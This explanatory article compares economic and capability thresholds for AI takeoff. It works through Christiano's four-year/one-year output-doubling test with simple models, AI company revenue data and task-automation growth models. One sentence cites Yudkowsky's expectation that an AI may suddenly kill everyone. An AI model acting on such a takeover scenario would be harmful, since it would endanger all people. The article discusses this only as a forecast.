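# How economic growth thresholds relate to capability thresholds in AI takeoff

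## What are economic thresholds and capability thresholds?

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with modest abilities and effects to AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work and transforms the economy. Researchers date this transition by two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as an AI system performing every cognitive task as well as a skilled person. An economic threshold is a level of output or growth, such as world output doubling in a single year. Machines able to do all of a society's mental work would presumably make that society much richer, but the two thresholds could still be reached years apart and in either order, because AI abilities raise output only when somebody uses them, and output depends on much else besides.

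### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the usual measure of the world economy. It is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it is not counted again. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for one country, and many writers on AI call GWP "world GDP".

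Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in output over time, so people debating takeoff often use doubling times instead. If output grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 35 |
| 9% | 8 |
| 19% | 4 |
| 30% | about 2.6 |
| 41% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the recent rate. Writers on AI often call growth of 30% a year or more "explosive". Output doubles in four years if it grows by a constant 19% a year, but also if growth rises from 10% in the first year to 15%, 22% and then 30% in the next three.

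World output once took far longer to double. *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, lists doubling times based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years and the next about 600, while the one that ended in 1975 took 15. This super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, stopped in the 1970s, and the next doubling on the list took 20 years. Tom Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses David Roodman's data instead and finds that the three doublings ending in 1977, 2000 and 2019 took 15, 23 and 19 years. A four-year doubling would be nearly four times as fast as the fastest of these.

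### Five ways to define a takeoff

People who argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often mean different things by those words. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, by Matthew Barnett, collects about a dozen definitions. Some concern how many AI projects take part, or how far progress departs from past trends. The ones that matter here differ in which events mark the beginning and end of takeoff.

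In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures a takeoff by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), could perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. The start and end points are both capability thresholds. Bostrom also describes progress between them in terms of capability, modeling the rate of change in intelligence as "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). The definition doesn't refer to economic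 output, and a takeoff of a few days could be over before any statistical office had collected data on it.

Economist Robin Hanson starts with an economic threshold, a jump in the growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides human history into eras with fairly steady doubling times: about 250,000 years for hunting and gathering, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson expects another such jump, after which the world economy would take between a week and a month to double. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a range of three weeks to three months, which is longer than the article's range.) He thinks the most likely cause is machines capable of doing most important mental tasks as well as people, because they would relieve the shortage of human time and attention,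 the economy's scarcest input. He adds that the forecast holds whether machines reach human level gradually or suddenly.

Christiano's four-year/one-year test, from a 2018 post, is also economic, but it concerns the order of events as well as their speed. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The word "slow" has confused many readers. Christiano's post has the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because AI that changes the economy gradually has to begin changing it sooner. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people hear "slow" as a prediction that powerful AI is a long way off.

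Barnett points out that world output might never double in a single year. He uses "no takeoff" to mean that growth will not reach a very high level, perhaps 30% in one year, even after people develop advanced AI. This too is a claim only about the economy, so someone could hold it and also expect superintelligent computers.

The last of the five comes from Baumann's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*. Baumann objects to Bostrom's starting point, human-level AI, because AI has a different profile of strengths and weaknesses from a person. By the time its worst ability reaches human level, most of the others will be far beyond it, so "human-level AI" marks the end of the transition rather than the start. Baumann proposes measuring the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems and timing its rise from, say, 10% to 90%.

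AI's share of the economy can change independently of the economy's growth rate. Suppose AI produces 10 units out of a world total of 100. If AI displaces people until it produces 90 of the 100, the takeoff is complete by Baumann's measure, but the economy has not grown. If people instead keep producing their 90 units, world output has to rise to 900 for AI to reach a 90% share. Baumann also suggests measuring the takeoff's duration in "economic time", in which one year is the progress made in a year at today's pace, about 3.5% growth. A transition during which the world economy quadrupled would last 40 years of economic time even if it took three calendar years. In a footnote, Baumann considers the case in which AI can do many tasks but nobody deploys it, and suggests counting the share of activity that AI *could* take over, which would make the measure a capability threshold.

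### Transformative AI: an ability described by its effect on growth

Other definitions mix the two kinds of threshold on purpose. The most widely used is "transformative AI", a term from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. In 2016 it defined this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a later note, Open Philanthropy complained that most people took the term to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business writing. It added that AI might more or less lock in such a transition well before it happened, just as the industrial revolution's effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to occur.

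In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is about 32% growth a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. This version of the definition looks purely economic, but the written version, as quoted in Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable.

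Cotra's definition describes an ability of software, measured by how much growth would accelerate if firms were free to use it. A tenfold acceleration caused by fusion power would not meet the definition. Suppose a company finishes a program that could run most of the world's offices and laboratories, but every government forbids its use and world output keeps growing at 3%. The program is still transformative AI, because growth would have risen tenfold if firms had been free to use it. Growth statistics could therefore confirm that transformative AI had arrived, but could not show that it had not.

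But this ability also depends on the economy around the software. The same program would add more to an economy with plenty of computer chips and robots than to one with few. Cotra specifies that economy by imagining that the model is dropped into the world as it is at the time, where output then doubles within a couple of years and keeps accelerating.

Cotra's reference point for a transformative system is a "virtual human" that could do whatever a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thinks this would be sufficient but not quite necessary, because a somewhat less capable system could also be transformative, though one far less capable on many dimensions could not. Her forecast uses the date when the computation to train one transformative model would become affordable as its marker, rather than growth or tasks.

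### Tasks weighted by what people earn from them

Davidson's threshold mixes ability and economics in a different way. In the summary of his study for Open Philanthropy, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does, or that somebody could in principle do remotely. Cognitive tasks include much of a plumber's work, such as looking at a leak and deciding what to try next.

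Tasks differ in importance, so Davidson weights each by the money that people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay for time spent on the task / total pay for all work

A task's weight is the total wages paid for the time workers spend on it. For example, someone who earns $40 an hour and spends ten hours a week on correspondence adds $400 a week to the weight of correspondence. Dividing the combined weight of the tasks AI can do by the combined weight of all tasks gives the percentage of work, measured by wages, that AI can do.

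Here, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish within a year by making it a priority. AI can "automate" the task only if there are also enough copies to replace everyone who does it. If a system could perform every task but running one copy took all the available chips, it would automate hardly any of them.

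World output was about $100 trillion, and roughly half of that went to pay for labour. At the 20% mark, AI could add about a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion, each year if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. Davidson admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be close to transforming the economy.

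Like Cotra's definition, this is a capability threshold expressed in economic units. AI can cross it without any change in output, and the weights stay at their 2020 values even if wages later change. The threshold is hard to observe because nobody has a full list of the world's tasks, and new ones keep appearing. The closest thing in practice may be GDPval, an OpenAI test that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes. OpenAI's economists looked for the tasks that take up the most time in 44 of the occupations that contribute most to US GDP, and built a test of 1,320 tasks from them. Although GDPval draws on economic data, it measures a model's ability rather than how many firms use the model or what they gain from it.

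### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson defines capability takeoff as the rise of AI's abilities from one stated level to a much higher one, and impact takeoff as the rise of AI's actual effect on the world, including its effect on economic output. He would measure impact takeoff as the time between AI having a significant effect, which for the economy might mean adding $5 trillion a year to output, and AI having a transformative one. He also uses the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, which can be measured without estimating AI's own contribution.

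A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can outpace the other. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces, and those barriers come down over decades, capabilities rise quickly but their effects arrive slowly. If more advanced systems are easier to adopt than their predecessors, the delay between invention and use keeps shrinking, and effects arrive in faster succession than the capabilities did. Even steady progress can look abrupt in output figures. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows faster than the rest of the economy but starts so small that total output barely moves until AI is almost transformative. Davidson considers impact takeoff probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast, since more factors influence it.

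Kokotajlo thinks GDP is overrated as a guide to AI takeoff. He argues that faster growth would almost certainly be an effect of AI's capabilities and so would come some time after them. The length of the delay and the amount of growth depend on three links between capability and output.

AI's effect on economic growth depends partly on which tasks it automates. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, investment buys effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, which funds more investment. Automating a given percentage of tasks can have a large or small effect on total output, depending on how essential the remaining tasks are to production.

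Another is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first availability to general use. Cotra's definition assumes diffusion is complete wherever it would be profitable, and Davidson's allows organisations a year of determined effort to adopt the technology. Real firms may take much longer or may never adopt it.

National accounts record the last of these. They value goods and services mostly at the prices people pay, so a nearly free AI service that replaces an expensive one can do a lot of useful work but add little to measured output.

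## What does the four-year/one-year doubling test measure?

Paul Christiano proposed the four-year/one-year test in 2018 to define more precisely a disagreement about how AI would arrive. He predicted that there would be "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. If the prediction comes true, the takeoff is "slow".

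### Why Christiano chose output

Christiano expected very powerful AI to have many consequences, of which faster growth was one of the simplest to state. He also thought growth would be a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantages.

The disagreement was about the years before superintelligence. Christiano expected AI that was "merely very powerful" to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, and stronger systems to raise it to 100% some years later. On the view he was arguing against, weaker systems would have little effect (a point still in dispute), so growth would go from 3% a year to something like 3,000% without a period at around 30%. The difference matters for planning because governments and companies would face the most powerful systems in a world already transformed by AI if takeoff were slow, but might face them in a world much like that of 2018 if it were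 fast.

That is why "slow" means larger effects sooner, provided that superintelligence arrives on the same day in both cases. Christiano was counting back from that day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff, counted forward from the present and objected that the day would not be the same. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict may still be further from today.

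A slow takeoff needn't be gentle. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slopes are still steep.

### A model with two kinds of output

Christiano worked out what the test implies in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The post's author doubted that AI would show up in GDP well before it became superintelligent, and found it hard to draw a plausible curve in which it did. Christiano answered with a simple model. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. (At one point the reply has "perfect complements" for this model, evidently a slip.)

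Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output *a* multiply by *g* every year. Total output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year from now. It doubles over that year if

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

The growth rate of the total keeps rising, because the fast-growing part makes up more and more of it. The first one-year doubling therefore starts when *a* reaches 1/(*g* − 2), and the four years just before that are the fastest four years so far. If output didn't double in those four years, it didn't double in any earlier four. AI output at the beginning of them was *a*/*g*⁴, so total output grew over the four years by a factor of

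(1 + *a*) / (1 + *a*/*g*⁴) = (*g* − 1) / (*g* − 2 + 1/*g*⁴).

Suppose AI output grows 2.5-fold a year. The first one-year doubling starts when *a* = 2 and total output is 3. A year later, AI output is 5 and the total is 6. Four years before the doubling started, AI output was 0.05 and the total was 1.05. Total output therefore grew by a factor of 2.85 over those four years, so the takeoff is slow. The table gives the same calculation for two faster rates.

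| Yearly growth factor of AI output (*g*) | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in each of the four years before | Factor over the four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.85 | slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 1.98 | on the boundary |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1%, 2%, 9%, 33% | 1.50 | fast |

The exact boundary is an annual growth factor of about 2.97. Christiano reached the same boundary with a verbal argument. He reasoned that if AI output triples each year, it goes from almost nothing to 100% of human output in four years, then from 100% to 300% in the next year, which is the first one-year doubling of total output.

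He also pointed out that human output would be growing too. If it grows 3% a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 0.97/(*g* − 2) times human output, and human output will have grown about 13% over the previous four years. That growth makes a four-year doubling slightly easier to reach and moves the boundary value of *g* from about 3 to about 3.2.

Slow and fast takeoffs, as the test defines them, would not be very different to live through. Even when AI output quadruples every year, the world economy grows by 9% and then 33% in the two years before its first one-year doubling. People may also get little warning in a slow takeoff. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, world output completes its first four-year doubling only about eight months before the one-year doubling begins. With 2.2-fold growth, the gap is nearly two years.

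The eight-year/two-year test is much harder to satisfy in this model. The first two-year doubling starts when *a* = 1/(*g*² − 2). For output to have doubled in the eight years before that, AI output must grow less than about 1.7-fold a year, or about 1.9-fold if human output grows 3% a year. An AI sector growing 2.5-fold a year would therefore produce a slow takeoff by the four-year/one-year test and a fast one by the eight-year/two-year test. Christiano presented the two tests as versions of the same prediction, but they can easily give different results when AI output grows steadily.

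In this model, the test measures how fast AI output grows from about 1% of human output to near parity. It doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose a company builds human-level AI tomorrow, but the world has only enough chips for it to do 1% as much work as people do. If the chip supply then lets AI output grow 2.5-fold a year, world output completes a four-year doubling about five years later and begins its first one-year doubling some months after that. The test counts this as a slow takeoff, even though human-level AI came before any of the growth. Less capable systems could produce the same growth curve if firms bought enough of them.

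### When people and AI work better together

AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A programmer who directs and checks AI-written code may get more done than the two would working separately. Christiano calls this complementarity, meaning that total output is larger than AI output plus human output, and he thinks it makes a slow takeoff more likely. If AI makes people more productive while it can still do little alone, growth starts to rise earlier. Later, growth rises less steeply, because AI output grows much faster than the human work it combines with.

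A small change to the model shows how much this can matter. Suppose total output is (1 + √*a*)², where *a* is now what AI could produce by itself. This expands to 1 + *a* + 2√*a*, and the last term is the gain from working together. If *a* quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling still starts at *a* = 0.5, but total output has grown by a factor of 2.67 over the previous four years, from 1.09 to 2.91. The same AI growth that gave a fast takeoff in the sum model therefore gives a slow one here, and the boundary between slow and fast moves from threefold annual growth in *a* to about 5.6-fold.

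The formula is only an illustration, and a fairly strong one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is 2 in this formula and infinite in the sum model. With an elasticity of 5, the boundary is at about 3.5.

Christiano gives perhaps a 30% chance that complementarity due to "horizon length", meaning how long a task AI can carry through on its own, would be enough by itself for an unambiguously slow takeoff. As long as AI handles short tasks better than long projects, people remain useful for coordinating the projects. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. On this view, a person would slow a very fast AI so much that human-AI teams would add little to what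 AI did alone. This participant called the question a crux and would think a slow takeoff likely if persuaded otherwise.

Christiano lists other things that the model leaves out and that would slow the growth of AI output. New computers take time to build, and large training runs are an input to AI progress, so doubling the supply of labour doesn't double the amount of research. Researchers also get in each other's way. Part of AI's recent growth came from rapid increases in investment, which become harder once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

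He sees two forces in the other direction. First, most AI systems might work on AI research, while most people do other things. If half of all AI labour went into AI research, progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Second, the economic return on running more copies of an AI is very small so far, but should eventually be at least as good as the return on adding workers. As that return rises, AI's economic value could grow faster than the computing power behind it.

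In the 2018 post, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. In the reply he raised it to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary, though his probability for a sudden leap, which the discussion had compared to the invention of teleportation, had fallen below 10%. Whether outcomes near the boundary count as fast could depend on how statisticians value AI research. If they counted the research at the present value of everything it would later make possible, output would rise earlier, and Christiano thinks a fast takeoff would then be fairly unlikely.

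### AI revenue and the threefold line

AI companies report revenue, though nobody measures AI output directly. Christiano thought the biggest question was how large that revenue would get before transformative AI. He thought a slow takeoff was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the likelihood of a slow takeoff would depend heavily on how investors valued speculative bets on AI.

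At the time, he guessed that revenue was in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which together seem to earn most of the money in frontier AI. Annualised revenue, or the "run rate", is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly factor |
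|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 |
| November 2026 | about $131 billion | 2 to 2.5 |

The last row combines two later reports. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives a run rate of $81 billion for Anthropic, which warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. Combined revenue has more than quadrupled over 2026 as a whole, above the threefold line. Since August it has grown at a pace below that line, although three months of approximate figures are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

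The two companies have also grown at very different rates. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025* (2026), and has grown about 2.5-fold since. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and has grown ninefold since. Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, so the combined figure is a better guide to AI as a whole. Adding Chinese companies would change it little, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of the two American companies' total.

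Run rates are rough measures because a company can extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* at the end of September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, about $20 billion more than the later report implies for the same time. Recurring revenue leaves out one-off sales, so if anything it should be the smaller number. *AI companies*, Epoch AI's database of company figures, treats run rate and recurring revenue as likely to be similar for most AI companies. Accounting methods also differ: when customers buy access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts all of it.

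Even revenue for a completed quarter, which needs no extrapolation, does not measure output. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). But GDP counts only the value that a company adds to what it buys from others, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, by Epoch AI's figures. Revenue also excludes whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. If a firm replaces staff with AI, produces no more than before, and the staff find no other work, AI revenue rises while world output stays the same.

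AI is also still too small for its present growth to settle the matter. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, about 0.2% of world output. In the sum model, the growth that matters comes later, as AI goes from roughly 1% to 100% of human output. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, though You and Bye call this calculation very naive. New industries normally slow down as they mature, from threefold growth to twofold, then to 50% a year and eventually to 20–30%. An AI sector that followed this path would drop below twofold growth long before it rivalled human output, and the world economy would never double in a year. You and Bye also consider the possibility that each new level of ability sets off its own round of adoption, as ChatGPT did in 2023 and coding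 agents did from late 2025. The revenue figures so far are consistent with both possibilities.

### Has output ever skipped a step?

Both forms of the test require output to have already doubled in 4*n* years or less before it doubles in *n* years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks this against estimates of world output going back more than ten thousand years, most of them from Brad DeLong. It finds two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

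The older exception is less certain because the records are sparse. Towards the end of the preceding period, output took about 15,000 years to complete a third of a doubling, so a full doubling at that pace would have taken about 45,000 years. Both exceptions rest on rough reconstructions, and according to a note from May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the analysis is temporarily wrong.

A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual but perhaps not unprecedented. The older exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, and people who expect AI to be a change of that size may not find the later record reassuring. The industrial revolution fits the pattern because output went through doublings of intermediate length before the 15-year doubling of the twentieth century. Since that doubling has already happened, the world could go straight to one of just under four years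 without breaking the pattern, but a one-year doubling would break it unless a four-year doubling came first.

### Cases the test handles badly

When output doubles in one year, it normally also doubles over a four-year interval containing that year. Suppose output grows 3% a year for three years, from 100 to 109, and then doubles to 218 in the fourth. It passes 200, double its starting level, before the fourth year ends. If overlapping intervals counted, almost every takeoff would count as slow. AI Impacts avoids this by requiring the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins. The calculations above use the same rule.

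Recoveries can also produce misleading doublings. If a war halved world output and output recovered fully the next year, that would count as a one-year doubling without AI. A milder slump could produce a false four-year doubling. If output fell from 100 to 60 and then climbed to 120 over four years, it would have doubled but would be only 20% above its old peak. Counting a doubling only when output reaches twice its previous peak would exclude both cases. Something similar appears in the historical data, where output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before, partly because it shrank between 1100 and 1300. Output had still doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so this is not a third exception.

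World output might also never double in a single year. In the sum model, it doesn't if AI output only doubles each year or grows more slowly, because human output slows the growth of the total. One participant in the discussion with Christiano imagined AI's value doubling every year and world output doubling during 2033, which the sum model rules out. If a four-year doubling happens and a one-year doubling never follows, "slow" is still a natural description. If neither happens, the test gives no useful answer, because calling every takeoff that isn't slow "fast" would put a century of 3% growth in the same class as a sudden leap. Barnett's "no takeoff" fits the century of 3% growth better, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's main expectation, in which growth stays at about 5% until an AI suddenly kills everyone. In close cases, the result would also depend on which basket of prices statisticians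 use to adjust for inflation.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) lets the public predict the result of Christiano's test. In spring 2025, the community forecast was a 57% chance of a slow takeoff, with a range of 40% to 65% among 221 forecasters.

That 57% is hard to reconcile with another forecast on the same site. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked about any four-year doubling before 2050, and 92 forecasters gave it a 43% chance. Both questions resolve on January 1, 2050, and a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling, so a slow takeoff can't be more likely than a four-year doubling. Differences between the groups of forecasters may explain part of the gap. Many of those answering Christiano's question may also have assumed that a one-year doubling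 will happen at some point and predicted only whether a four-year doubling would come first. In that case, the 57% is a forecast about the order of events, not about whether growth will speed up at all.

Forecasters gave the eight-year/two-year form a 61% chance in Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), four points higher than the four-year/one-year form. If AI output grew steadily, the forecast should be lower, because the eight-year/two-year form is harder to satisfy. The forecasters may expect AI output to grow slowly at first and faster later, but there were only 45 of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

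## How much growth follows from automating part of the work?

World output would have to grow much faster than it does now to double in four years. Economists estimate how much AI could raise growth by dividing the economy's work into tasks and calculating how output changes when machines take over some of them. The result depends on how much work machines take over, how quickly they do so, and how much the remaining human work limits output.

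### The task model

A restaurant has to buy food, cook it, serve it and wash up. If a machine did the washing up for free, the person who used to do it could help in the kitchen and the restaurant would serve more meals, but buying, cooking and serving would still limit how many. The task model treats the whole economy this way. Tasks that stay slow or costly are weak links, which limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

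In Christiano's argument about complementarity, the elasticity of substitution measured how well AI and people can replace each other. In the task model, a machine that can do a task completely replaces the person doing it, and the elasticity, *e*, measures how well one task can replace another. At *e* = 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of all the others. Every task remains essential whenever *e* is below one.

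Suppose that labour is the only input and that there are many equally costly tasks. If *y* is the amount done of each task, output is

*Y* = (average of *y*^((*e*−1)/*e*))^(*e*/(*e*−1)).

Start with one worker on each task, so that every *y* is 1 and *Y* is 1. Machines then take over a share *s* of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. Because *e* is below one, the exponent (*e*−1)/*e* is negative, and the terms for the unlimited tasks shrink to zero. The workers who did those tasks move to the others, which now have 1/(1−*s*) workers each. Output becomes

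*Y* = [(1−*s*) × (1/(1−*s*))^((*e*−1)/*e*)]^(*e*/(*e*−1)) = (1−*s*)^(−1/(1−*e*)).

If some tasks cost more than others, *s* is a share of total cost rather than of the number of tasks. The table shows the increase in output for three values of *s*, and the extra growth per year if the change takes four or twenty years.

| Share of work that becomes free | *e* | Output multiplies by | Growth per year over 4 years | Growth per year over 20 years |
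|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.25 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.56 | 12% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 19% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 | 41% | 7% |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 78% | 12% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 100 | 216% | 26% |

The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. With a fixed recipe (*e* = 0), machines that take over half the work in four years double output in that time, even without any other source of growth. If they take over 90% of the work but need twenty years to do it, they raise annual growth by an average of only about 12 percentage points. If the economy would have grown 3% a year anyway, doubling output in four years requires machines to take over about 44% of the work in that time at *e* = 0, or 25% at *e* = 0.5.

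Growth accelerates as automation proceeds, which the averages don't show. Suppose machines take over 90% of the work in twenty equal yearly steps and *e* is 0. Output grows by 5% in the first year and 45% in the last, because each step removes a larger fraction of the work that is left. Going from 80% to 90% doubles output, just as the first 50% did. Once automation stops, the economy stays richer but goes back to its old growth rate.

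### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out capital, so its estimate can be too high at first. Workers who move to new tasks need buildings, vehicles and tools. In the textbook growth model, with a third of income going to capital, doubling the effective supply of labour immediately raises output by only 59%. Output doubles only after the capital stock has doubled too, which takes years of investment. AI also needs chips and electricity, so the work it does still costs money.

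This estimate also leaves out new ideas. If AI speeds up research too, the gain may not be a one-time increase, because technology would keep improving.

The formula also leaves out new goods. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people freed from old work have often gone on to make new things. New tasks are awkward to add to the model because each essential one is another possible weak link and can lower output. One workaround is to treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way of tilling soil.

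### What past automation did

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the task model to measure how much of past US growth came from automation. It starts from growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of more labour and more capital. This averaged 1.2% a year in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023.

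To apply the model, they needed the share of tasks that machines performed in each decade. No statistical agency collects this data, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each one machines did. By this measure, the automated share of private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

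If machines take over a steady fraction *x* of the remaining tasks each year, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises what each worker contributes by about *x*/(1−*e*) a year. With *x* at 1.7% and *e* at 0.3, the paper's main value, the increase is 2.4%. This measure of labour productivity actually rose by 2.3% a year, which leaves nothing for people getting better at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti put the combined contribution of such improvement and all other sources at −0.1% a year or less. They suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950.

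Machines, by contrast, did improve at the tasks they performed. Their productivity at those tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, and at least 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. These figures are minimums if the tasks machines took over had above-average labour costs. That assumption rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines.

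In this account, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine costs the same. The savings come later, as the machine keeps improving. If machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines would have made the same set of tasks cheaper, while all the other tasks limited output.

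These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 instead increases the gap to 6.2 points. The broad claim that growth came from using machines for more and more tasks is easier to accept than any of these numbers.

### The simulated future

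To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation leads to more automation. Part of output funds research, research produces ideas, and those ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in both ordinary production and research. They assume that people get better at each task by 0.5% a year, the country invests 20% of its output, and the population grows 1% a year. They run the model twice, once with machines improving at the pace seen in private business and once with machines improving at the pace seen in computers.

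In the slow case, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year in 2020 to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2040 is then about 2% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. (The March 2026 version of the paper also gives a gain of 13% by 2060, but its growth rates imply a date closer to 2075.) The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3% of them.

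Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and computers arrived, so a major invention need not raise the growth rate. Jones still thinks AI could well raise it once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Damage can come sooner, because breaking a single link is enough to cause it.

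In the fast case, every machine in the economy improves relative to people as quickly as machines in the computer industry have. This case is called "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In Jones's slides from May 2026, simulated growth starts at 4.7% in 2020 and reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times what the old trend would give. Growth was slower in the March version, at just under 10% in 2040, but income still became infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Actual US growth in the early 2020s was far below the simulated rate, so the dates are best read as years since machines began to improve this fast.

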